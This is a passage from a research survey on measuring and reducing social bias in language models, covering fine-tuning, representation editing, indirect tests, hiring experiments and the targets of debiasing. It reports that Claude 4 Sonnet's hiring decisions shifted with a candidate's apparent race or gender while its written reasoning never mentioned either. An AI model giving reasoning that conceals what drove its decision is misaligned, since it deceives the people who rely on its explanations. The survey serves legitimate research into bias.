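Supervised fine-tuning and DPO used training examples from StereoSet. For example, the preferred continuation of "The physicist was getting ready to go to work" describes a young woman, and the rejected one describes an older white man. A third method, the task vector, trains a copy of the model to be more biased, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Safe RLHF trains the model with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

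| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 | 53.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1 | 81.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 85.9 | 43.4 | 60.8 |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 93.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 44.8 |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 52.6 | 91.6 | 46.7 | 73.7 |
| Prompt: review the first answer | 82.7 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 70.1 |
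| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 95.5 | 92.1 | 80.7 | 85.5 |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 82.8 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 61.9 |

Prompting usually worked better than fine-tuning. The task vector was the only training method with comparable results, but it seriously harmed other abilities. It lowered Llama's accuracy by 22.6 points on a reading test and by 34 points on a test of cause and effect. DPO and supervised fine-tuning left these abilities almost unchanged. Safe RLHF made all four models worse on BBQ, possibly because the reward for helpfulness discouraged "can't tell" answers.

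Step-by-step reasoning was the best method for all four models on longer conversations with open-ended answers. Rewriting the question, which had worked so well on BBQ, helped much less, because a long conversation is harder to rewrite without changing its meaning. Across five sizes of Qwen 2.5, prompting worked better on larger models, while training worked about equally well at every size.

The scoring counts an answer as unbiased if it picks the person who defies the stereotype, even though the question gives no grounds for picking anyone. A model that always picked one of the two people at random would therefore score 50. The training data also differed a lot from the test questions, so the small effect of fine-tuning shows that training on StereoSet transfers poorly, but is weaker evidence about what training on more similar material could do.

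*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, turning each into three steps for a language model. Given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, a model might recognise the stereotype, think of a leader who contradicts it, such as Jacinda Ardern, and describe how she led. A model can learn the steps by training on 500 worked examples or from one example in the prompt, or it can use them to revise its own first answer.

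Raj and colleagues compared their approach with eleven earlier debiasing methods on five benchmarks. They used three models, including the recent Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. The two versions with revision had the best average ranks on every model, while fine-tuning alone gave only modest gains. Fine-tuning with revision came first on the smallest model, but revision alone came first on the two larger ones, so training may add little once a model is good at following instructions.

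The best versions reached an average bias of 2% while answering 90% of reasoning questions correctly. Some rival methods matched the low bias but lost much of their reasoning ability. Training on gender examples also reduced other kinds of bias by up to 14.8%. (The paper gives this figure as a percentage in one place and as percentage points in another.)

Revision takes more computation per query because the model must answer twice. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a model that handles social cues differently from one that has become better at giving answers that score well on benchmarks.

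### What fine-tuning leaves inside the model

Separating those two possibilities requires measuring outputs and representations together. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) does this with the same prompts for both measurements, on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma. Each prompt pairs a neutral phrase with a job or other term, as in "My friend is a nurse" or "Someone I know loves boxing".

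For every job, the model wrote 60 continuations. A larger model then labelled each one female, male or neutral, using only explicit signs such as pronouns. With F, M and N as the three counts, the score for a job is

(F − M) / (F + M + N)

It runs from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female). To summarise a whole category, such as professions, Bouchouchi and colleagues measure how far the scores of its members spread around their average μ:

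polarisation = average of |score − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

Polarisation is 0.9 if nurses score 0.9 and electricians score −0.9, but 0 if both score 0.5. It therefore measures differences in how the model treats jobs, not a general tendency to write about women or men.

For the internal measurement, they took the model's representation at the last word of the prompt. At each layer, they worked out a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then compared how widely the jobs spread along it with how widely they spread along 200 random directions. Months, languages, diseases and colours served as controls, since they should have little to do with gender.

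Before fine-tuning, the models' continuations were strongly stereotyped for professions and somewhat less so for sports. Nurses and secretaries were almost always women, and electricians and butchers almost always men. The controls were far less polarised. The models' internal representations matched this pattern, with the jobs that lay furthest toward "she" also being the ones most often described as female. Earlier studies had found only weak links between internal bias and outputs. Bouchouchi and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies measuring the two with different prompts and datasets.

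They then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples from GenderAlign, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and a set of pronoun sentences. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following changed little, but the outputs changed a great deal. Llama's score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17, which means that in 60 continuations, men outnumbered women by 54 before fine-tuning and by about 10 after. Scores for professions and sports moved closer to those for the controls, though less so in Mistral.

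The change inside Llama was much smaller. The jobs were still spread more widely along the gender direction than along random directions. They also stayed in the same order, so the fine-tuned model's representations predicted the original model's stereotypes about as well as the original representations did. Adversarial prompting brought back the bias in the outputs. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly controls whether the model expresses its gender associations, rather than removing them.

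A correlation can't show that a model uses these associations when it generates text, so Bouchouchi and colleagues subtracted the gender direction from the representation of every word at every layer of the original Llama. Polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about the same level as after fine-tuning. Doing the same to the fine-tuned model weakened the bias that adversarial prompts had brought back. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the stereotyped outputs.

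Removing one direction works well here, even though word embeddings keep most of their gender clusters after the same treatment, because the two tests measure different things. The labelling counts only explicit signs of gender, such as "she" and "he", which are also the words that define the direction. A model that described nurses as caring and electricians as tough without using a pronoun would score zero. A model that could no longer write "she" at all would also score zero, so anyone using this method should also check that the model still gets the pronoun right after "the queen".

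Bouchouchi and colleagues also tested Llama on two more realistic tasks. Fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for people learning English, but it didn't reduce the bias in bedtime stories about the same jobs. Removing the gender direction from the original model did help with stories, which suggests that associations fine-tuning had left in place were still shaping them. A story about a character gives a model more chances to choose a gender than the short, structured examples used for training, so anyone debiasing a story-writing system would need to test it on stories.

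### Effects on other groups

Reducing a model's gender bias can change how it treats race, religion or disability, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* measured such side effects in 160 experiments, each targeting gender, race, religion or profession. It tested two kinds of projection, a prompt, and BiasEdit, which changes a small part of the weights. None of these is fine-tuning in the usual sense, though BiasEdit comes close.

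StereoSet's combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 33 of the 160 experiments, or 20.6%. Each experiment included three checks on biases it hadn't targeted, and the score worsened significantly in 31.5% of these checks. Efforts to reduce racial bias, for instance, lowered the combined score for professions by an average of 3.2 points.

Because the combined score includes language ability, some of this harm is general damage to the model rather than new prejudice. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for its target in 72.5% of experiments, the best rate of the four, but its results varied the most. The figures for religion are especially unreliable because the test had only 78 items on religion, so a single item moves the score by more than a point.

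In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to fine-tune three models on 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on all nine kinds of bias. Overall accuracy rose for every group on every model, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5.

Separating the ambiguous questions, where the only correct answer is that one can't tell, from the informative ones reveals a problem. The table gives the change in accuracy on the ambiguous questions, in percentage points.

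| Subject of the question | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

All three models got worse at questions about physical appearance, and Llama also got significantly worse on disability and sexual orientation. This didn't show in the totals because accuracy on informative questions about appearance rose by 9 to 25 points. The models had apparently become more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the text supports an answer but lowers it otherwise.

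Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, so these results don't show that the models became more prejudiced about appearance. A model that wrongly names someone may choose against the stereotype as easily as with it. The Qwen figures also need some caution, because the paper prints a p-value of 1.611 for one of them, and a p-value can't exceed 1.

Xu and colleagues were more optimistic about the same kind of training. They found that DPO on gender examples alone reduced other biases about as well as DPO on examples of every kind. The two findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues accept any answer that avoids the stereotype, while Paraschou and colleagues accept only "can't tell". A model that starts naming people who defy stereotypes would therefore score better on the first measure and worse on the second. Most of the side effects that Paraschou and colleagues measured were good.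 Xu and colleagues' results depended more on the model. Most of their fine-tuning helped Llama 3.1, but almost all of it made Qwen 2.5 worse. An average over all groups can easily hide the harmful side effects, so anyone who fine-tunes a model against gender bias should check its answers about each of the other groups separately, and separate ambiguous questions from informative ones.

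## Checking debiased models in indirect tests and real tasks

Most debiasing experiments measure success on word vectors, word probabilities or multiple-choice questions. But people use language systems for work such as screening job applications, flagging abusive comments and writing stories. A better score on these tests doesn't guarantee that a debiased system will do this work more fairly.

### Whether cleaner vectors make fairer applications

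Researchers who debias embeddings assume that less biased embeddings will make the programs built on them less biased. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption by making embeddings both less and more stereotyped and measuring how the programs' bias changed.

They used word2vec and fastText, a related method that builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. They changed the bias by removing up to 5% of the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakened the stereotype, and removing ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthened it. Adjusting the vectors moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together. They avoided methods that subtract a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these leave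 the clusters of stereotyped words in place.

For each altered embedding, researchers computed WEAT effect sizes and trained a program to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. They then compared the program's precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) across groups.

Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT and application bias held in every setting. On the English pronoun task, which is the most like WEAT because both use career words, application bias had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT for word2vec but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers had adjusted the finished vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text. The Spanish tests of gender bias showed no positive correlation.

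Mismatched word lists explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests, so that both measures covered the same bias. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even on pronouns, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

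Developers often fine-tune language models for a task, and bias can enter at that stage too. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it for two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

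Applying SentenceDebias at up to 50 times its normal strength hardly changed the biography classifier's gender gaps. The same was true of adding random noise to RoBERTa's word vectors, and of skipping pretraining and starting from random weights. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's. The gaps across the 28 occupations correlated with those of the untreated model at 0.96 after the strongest debiasing and at 0.93 without pretraining.

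A model with no pretraining can only have learned its occupational stereotypes from the fine-tuning biographies, so the biographies were probably the main source of the gaps. A regression supports this. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning went with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

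Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation didn't help much either. The gaps still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Balancing doesn't change how the biographies describe men and women, so the classifier could still learn from the descriptions.

Pretraining mattered more for classifying toxic comments. RoBERTa classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. When Steed and colleagues removed every fine-tuning comment that mentioned such identity terms, pretrained models still showed much the same pattern of errors, but models without pretraining no longer did. A developer therefore can't assume that a problem comes only from the pretrained model or only from the fine-tuning data.

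Debiasing during fine-tuning may work better, but it can be superficial. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) measured how easily gender could be extracted from models debiased this way. Some showed low bias on their task but still had plenty of gender information in their internal representations. Retraining only the final classification layer restored the bias. A debiased model therefore needs another bias test when it is reused for a new task.

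### Using the same prompts for both measures

In 2026, however, Bouchouchi and colleagues measured models' internal gender associations and their output on the same prompts, and found a strong link between the two.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found an even closer match in models they prompted without further training. They used 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, such as a physician and a secretary. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations, then gave it the same choice as a multiple-choice question. With each method, they measured how much more often the model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models tested.

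A correlation this high means the occupations kept their relative positions, but the bias could still shrink. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the sentences became multiple-choice questions. The tests also used the same sentences and pairs of occupations, which makes their close agreement less surprising.

An intrinsic measure's correlation with application bias can depend on the dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several application measures on a shared dataset. When the paper computed the intrinsic measure on a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias.

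The link also varies between models. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, compared stereotypes in models' embeddings with those in their output and found a correlation of 0.55 for the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.39 for BERT. The BERT correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Bouchouchi and colleagues compared jobs within a model, which helps explain where its stereotyped text comes from. Steed and colleagues changed a model and then trained it on new data, which is closer to what a developer does when adapting a downloaded debiased model. Removing bias from the model itself probably has a better chance of helping if the developer only prompts it. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend this approach because none of the debiasing prompts they tried worked consistently. *Intrinsic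 Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (2025) also argues for reducing bias before a model goes into use.

### Indirect questions

Before release, chatbots usually go through alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. An aligned model may reject a stereotype stated directly but reproduce it when answering a less obvious question.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this with racial stereotypes. In explicit prompts, they asked a model how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked the model to match the words itself. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence or for good and bad traits. They used 9,232 prompts in all, and random matching would score 50% on the implicit ones.

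Explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 8.13% in the aligned version, which differs only in its later training. Implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A developer who used only the explicit questions would have concluded that alignment had almost solved the problem.

Sun and colleagues argue that this happens because alignment makes the model more likely to interpret an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so its training against racist answers doesn't take effect. They tested this on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They recorded its internal representations of "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. This reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons fell the most, from 90% to 57.5%.

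Fine-tuning the smaller model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered its implicit bias further, to 42.4%, and also reduced its explicit bias. But when Sun and colleagues trained all the layers, the model failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of the questions in one check, up from 0.7%. Training only the earlier layers kept this figure to 3.7% and reduced implicit bias just as much.

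The 91.4% figure is hard to interpret because "black" also has negative associations as a colour. The score was 93.6% when the prompts made clear that the words meant colours. It fell to 38.5%, below the level expected from random matching, when the prompts used names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake. Much of the measured bias may therefore concern the colour rather than race. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for judging offence. The result with names is more relevant to a hiring program, which processes names rather than colour words.

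Two earlier studies by members of the same team support indirect tests more broadly. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that models that appear unbiased in direct tests still form biased associations. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Dialect is a useful cue because it can reveal people's backgrounds even when they don't mention race and their names are removed from an application.

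One objection to word association tests is that they force a model to produce an association it might never use in a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined this with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest a wealthy background. For each surname, eight recent models had to divide 100 points among outcomes of different status, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones. The gap was largest in Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 62 points.

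The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid whose profiles differed only by name. For five of the eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference between elite and common surnames was negligible, which Abdullah X had defined in advance as less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The strength of a model's association hardly predicted the effect on its decisions, with a correlation of 0.20.

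Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the true value could lie between about −0.6 and 0.8. The individual results are better evidence, because Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association and still treated applicants alike. But the profiles gave clear evidence of each applicant's merits, so a surname was less likely to affect the decision. Association tests are most useful for finding stereotypes that a developer should then test in real decisions.

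### Refusals and neutral answers

Many tests count a refusal, or an answer such as "can't tell", as unbiased. This makes sense when the question gives no basis for choosing, but under this rule a model that refuses every question about social groups gets a perfect score. That model might still consistently favour one group in a task that requires a choice. Researchers can check for this by altering the model's internal representations so that it refuses less often and comparing how often it chooses each group, or by asking a question that requires an answer.

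In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tried the second approach on models that interpret images. They generated 60 images of workers in each of 15 occupations, with faces hidden or turned away, and a person checked that nothing visible showed the worker's gender. When asked what the worker was doing, three of the four models almost always avoided mentioning gender. The researchers then asked the models to guess whether each worker was male or female. The table shows the percentage of images for which each model guessed "male" and the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women.

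| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |

The neutral descriptions had hidden the models' strong tendency to assume that people are male. For hairdressers, this tendency goes against the stereotype, so a test that only looks for stereotyped answers would count it as fair. In some cases, such as babysitters, the models' internal representations leaned female even though the models guessed male.

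How much this matters depends on the use. A program that writes picture captions can leave gender out, as three of these models did. But translating captions into a language with gendered job titles often requires choosing a gender, and a program could use the masculine word for "hairdresser" nearly every time.

### Hiring with realistic details

In earlier hiring tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this still worked in more realistic conditions. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

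With these basic prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and location to the prompts, along with a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no.

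Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the commercial models explained their reasoning before answering, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For the 10% test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because it rejected nearly everyone. A prompt that works in one version of a hiring program may therefore fail after a minor revision.

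Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing language about diversity from the company description left the gaps about the same size, so that language didn't explain them. Benchmarks that test only for traditional stereotypes could miss this bias or even score it favourably.

Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned at length before each decision and was 10 to 11 points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

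Even without a name, a résumé can reveal race through other details. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, but race was probably the main reason, because editing out the models' representation of race greatly reduced the gap.

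This editing worked better than instructions. At each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the model's representations of text about each of two groups and used the difference between the averages to find a direction u of length 1. They then moved every representation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If one group averages 2 along u and the other averages 6, b is 4, and every representation ends up at 4. Hard debiasing would move them all to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried this in the Gemma 3 models, the models stopped giving valid answers.

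Editing to the midpoint brought the gaps in the open models below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The directions came from invented scenarios, but the edit still worked well on real résumés. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method needs access to a model's internal representations, so a company that uses a commercial model over the internet normally can't apply it. The tests also left out parts of real hiring, such as detailed job descriptions.

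Other work suggests that a fair result in one task can hide differences that might matter in another. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked in three small models for a direction that represents a user's expertise. They compared sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with sentences from people who had studied the topic for years. They then asked work-related questions and added the user's gender, race or income. Gender and race changed the user's position along the expertise direction but had little effect on how hard the answers were to read, while income affected both.

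The same direction could influence hiring recommendations. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters normally recommended hiring 49.6% of a set of applicants. This rose to 74.6% when Fuentes and Mueller pushed the model's representations toward expertise and fell to 24.8% when they pushed the other way. But they chose the size of the push, so the experiment doesn't show that the naturally occurring differences between groups are large enough to change the recommendations.

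### Stories, user profiles and language exercises

Writing tasks need their own tests. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven chatbots on three short tests of gender and occupation and three more realistic tasks. One of the short tests measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories about children who grow up to do various jobs, profiles of imaginary product users, and short texts for English learners.

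The short tests did not help in choosing a model for the realistic tasks. The model with the least bias on a short test also had the least bias on a writing task only about one time in seven, as expected by chance. The writing tasks also gave largely different results from each other, so a model that did well on stories might do badly on user profiles. Seven models are a small sample, but Bouchouchi and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning reduced stereotypes in language exercises but left them in bedtime stories.

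Lum and colleagues criticise developers for relying on tests far from real use. Google tested PaLM 2 on BBQ, and Anthropic reported that Claude 2 did better on it than Claude 1. Few users would ask questions like those in BBQ, such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths. An improved BBQ score in a system card, a developer's published report on a new model, is therefore weak evidence about how the model will screen résumés or write stories.

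A model can include equal numbers of male and female characters and still describe them differently, so counting them isn't enough. Gadhia and colleagues also asked for stories with the worker's gender specified, and compared the stories' vocabulary and tone, including how favourably each presented its main character.

### A checking procedure

A developer can combine the methods from these studies into a fairly short check:

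1. Decide what the system will be used for and how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable. Abdullah X set this limit before running the test, which prevents anyone from choosing a convenient one afterwards.
2. Collect realistic inputs and make matched versions that differ only in a name or pronoun. Make further versions with indirect cues, such as a college or dialect.
3. Run the original and debiased systems on the same inputs. Test the complete system, after any fine-tuning and with the prompt that people will actually use.
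4. Change details that shouldn't affect fairness, such as the company description, the number of places available and the format of the answer.
5. Record refusals and neutral answers separately. If there are many, add questions that require a choice.
6. Look for differences in either direction, including those that go against the usual stereotype, and read a sample of the text for differences in how it describes people.

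Matched versions make it easier to tell a real difference from chance, because the developer can count how often changing the name changes the decision. Suppose a hiring program assesses 400 résumés, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and its decision changes for 40 of them, 30 in favour of the woman and 10 in favour of the man. The interview rates then differ by 5 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If a second program's decision changes for 200 of the résumés, 110 in favour of the woman and 90 in favour of the man, the difference is also 5 points, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The second program also has a more basic fault, because changing the name alters half of its decisions.

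## What each method counts as unbiased

Removing a bias means moving a system toward some other state, and every debiasing method assumes what that state should be. Developers often leave this normative target unstated. The targets differ even for a simple sentence about a nurse whose gender nobody has mentioned:

"The nurse said that ___ would be back in an hour."

In the United States, 87.3% of nurses are women, according to the labour statistics that Marin-Llobet and colleagues used in their study of image models. A system might fill the blank with "she", "he" or "they". The last two rows of the table give alternative targets that the main debiasing methods don't use.

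| Method or measure | What it treats as unbiased | What it asks of the nurse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Neutral words lie equally far from both members of a gendered pair | The vector for "nurse" is as close to "she" as to "he" |
| Linear erasure | No linear classifier can read gender from the vectors | The representation of the nurse gives no linear clue to gender |
| CDA and CDS | Swapping gendered words changes nothing else | "She" and "he" are equally likely |
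| Stereotype score | The model prefers the stereotype in 50% of test pairs | Nothing, since only the total over many sentences matters |
| Fine-tuning | Answers resemble those that raters or authors preferred | Whatever the preferred answers do in similar sentences |
| Matching statistics | Proportions in the output match those in the world | "She" about 87% of the time |
| Difference awareness | The system treats groups differently only where the facts or the task require it | It depends on what the sentence is for |

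### What the targets require

Training on gender-swapped text aims for a model that gives any text and its swapped copy the same probability. Let k stand for "The nurse said that". These words contain nothing to swap, so the swapped copy of "k she" is "k he", and the two must be equally probable:

P(she | k) = P(k, she) / P(k) = P(k, he) / P(k) = P(he | k)

"The king said that" is different because its swapped copy begins with "The queen". The model can keep writing "he" for kings as long as it writes "she" equally often for queens.

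Hard debiasing is a weaker requirement because it moves the vector for "nurse", but a program built on the vectors can still learn to write "she" from its own training data. Complete erasure is stricter. It would remove the gender that the writer stated in "The nurse said that she would be back in an hour", along with any stereotype.

A model can reach the target stereotype score of 50% without being balanced on any single sentence. For example, a model that prefers "she" for both nurses and engineers gets exactly 50% on those two pairs. A model that reproduced labour statistics perfectly would give "she" a probability of 87.3% for the nurse, which would count only as a preference for the stereotype. On a test made up of occupations where the stereotype matches the majority, this model would score 100%, as far from the target as possible.

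With fine-tuning, what counts as unbiased depends on who wrote or chose the training answers, and they don't all agree. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is always "can't tell", so a model trained on them should learn not to guess the nurse's gender. Xu and colleagues' training examples favour answers that contradict the stereotype, so a model trained on those might learn to make the nurse a man.

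Matching real statistics still involves judgment, because someone has to choose the statistic. The 87.3% figure describes American nurses in recent years, and a story set in another country or decade would need a different number.

### How the answer changes with the task

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish three kinds of bias test. Descriptive tests have factual answers. Normative tests concern what should happen, so their answers depend on stated values. Correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed were correlation tests. The nurse sentence is also a correlation test, and it has no right answer until someone decides what the sentence is for.

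| Task | Example | Treating women and men alike | Matching statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving a pronoun | "The nurse phoned the surgeon because she was running late" | Ignore gender when deciding who was late | The nurse was late |
| Job advertisement | "The nurse will plan ___ own shifts" | "Their" | "Her" |
| Story | "Write a story about a nurse" | A woman in half of the stories | A woman in about 87% |
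| Workforce question | "Are women overrepresented among nurses?" | "Neither women nor men are" | "Yes" |

In the pronoun task, using gender statistics about occupations improves average accuracy but concentrates the errors on people whose gender is less common in their job. Suppose 30% of surgeons are women and writers refer to the nurse and the surgeon equally often. "She" then refers to the nurse in 0.873 / (0.873 + 0.30), or 74%, of cases. A program that always links "she" to the nurse and "he" to the surgeon would be right 79% of the time overall, but wrong about every female surgeon and every male nurse. Most real sentences contain better evidence, such as who needed advice from whom, so it is reasonable to want a program that relies on that evidence and treats sentences without it as ambiguous.

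A strong statistical association can override a gender stated in the text. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." into Turkish and then back into English. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse." The association between nurses and women caused this error, even though "brother" already gave the nurse's gender.

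A job advertisement addresses people who don't yet have the job, so the current share of women in it has no bearing on who should apply. US federal law also generally prohibits discrimination by sex, though Wang and colleagues note exceptions, such as when a job genuinely requires a particular characteristic. Both "their" and "You will plan your own shifts" work well here.

A proportion such as 87% female only makes sense over many stories. A publisher who wants children to see nursing as open to everyone might want half the nurses to be female, while a novelist describing an American hospital might prefer the real share. For open tasks like this, Wang and colleagues recommend leaving the choice to the user. Since 2018, Google Translate has similarly offered both "he" and "she" for short Turkish sentences with no stated gender.

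Facts alone can settle only one of the four questions, the one about the workforce, and treating women and men alike gives it a false answer.

### Erring toward neutrality

Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" could be useful in some applications. They still recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality", because a program can amplify a stereotype as well as repeat it. Their example is a web search for a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 nearly identical student pages. If an embedding places computing terms nearer to men's names, a search engine that uses it could rank a student named John above one named Mary. Fewer people would then find Mary's page, and women would have a harder time gaining recognition in the field.

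The reasoning in this hypothetical example is sound. Most computer scientists may be men, but the directory already shows that Mary is a doctoral student in computer science, so her name adds no information about how well her page fits the search. Similarly, when a job application shows that a nurse is qualified, the nurse's gender adds no information about how well they fit the job.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also consider the objection that embeddings only reflect society, so people should debias society instead. They reply that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, and that less biased ones could help reduce society's bias in a small way. They add that machine learning should at least not make that bias worse.

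However, neutrality is not always the cautious choice. A researcher who uses word vectors to study how newspapers write about women's work needs the associations intact, and a chatbot that answers the workforce question neutrally misinforms its user. The recommendation is much more convincing for programs used to judge individuals than for those used to describe groups.

### Keeping the knowledge and restricting its use

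Caliskan and colleagues expect any system that learns enough about language to understand and produce it to learn historical associations too, including objectionable ones. An early draft of their paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, defines prejudice as a bias that people can identify only by its harmful consequences. If that is right, no algorithm can find prejudice by examining vectors alone, because the link between "nurse" and "she" arises in the same way as the link between flowers and pleasantness. The draft concludes that developers can't eliminate prejudice entirely and must use knowledge of the society to compensate for it.

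The published paper recommends stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable. It suggests, among other things, keeping what a system learns from text in a separate module and adding explicit rules of conduct. Bryson (2016), one of the paper's three authors, argues that children may also learn bias from language, but adults can tell them to regard every person as just as important as themselves. On this view, it is acceptable for a hiring program to learn that most nurses are women, as long as a rule stops it from using this fact to rank applicants.

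A system also needs to be able to recognise gender or race to follow a rule about it. In Sun and colleagues' study, for example, models showed more racial bias when they interpreted "black" as a colour rather than a race.

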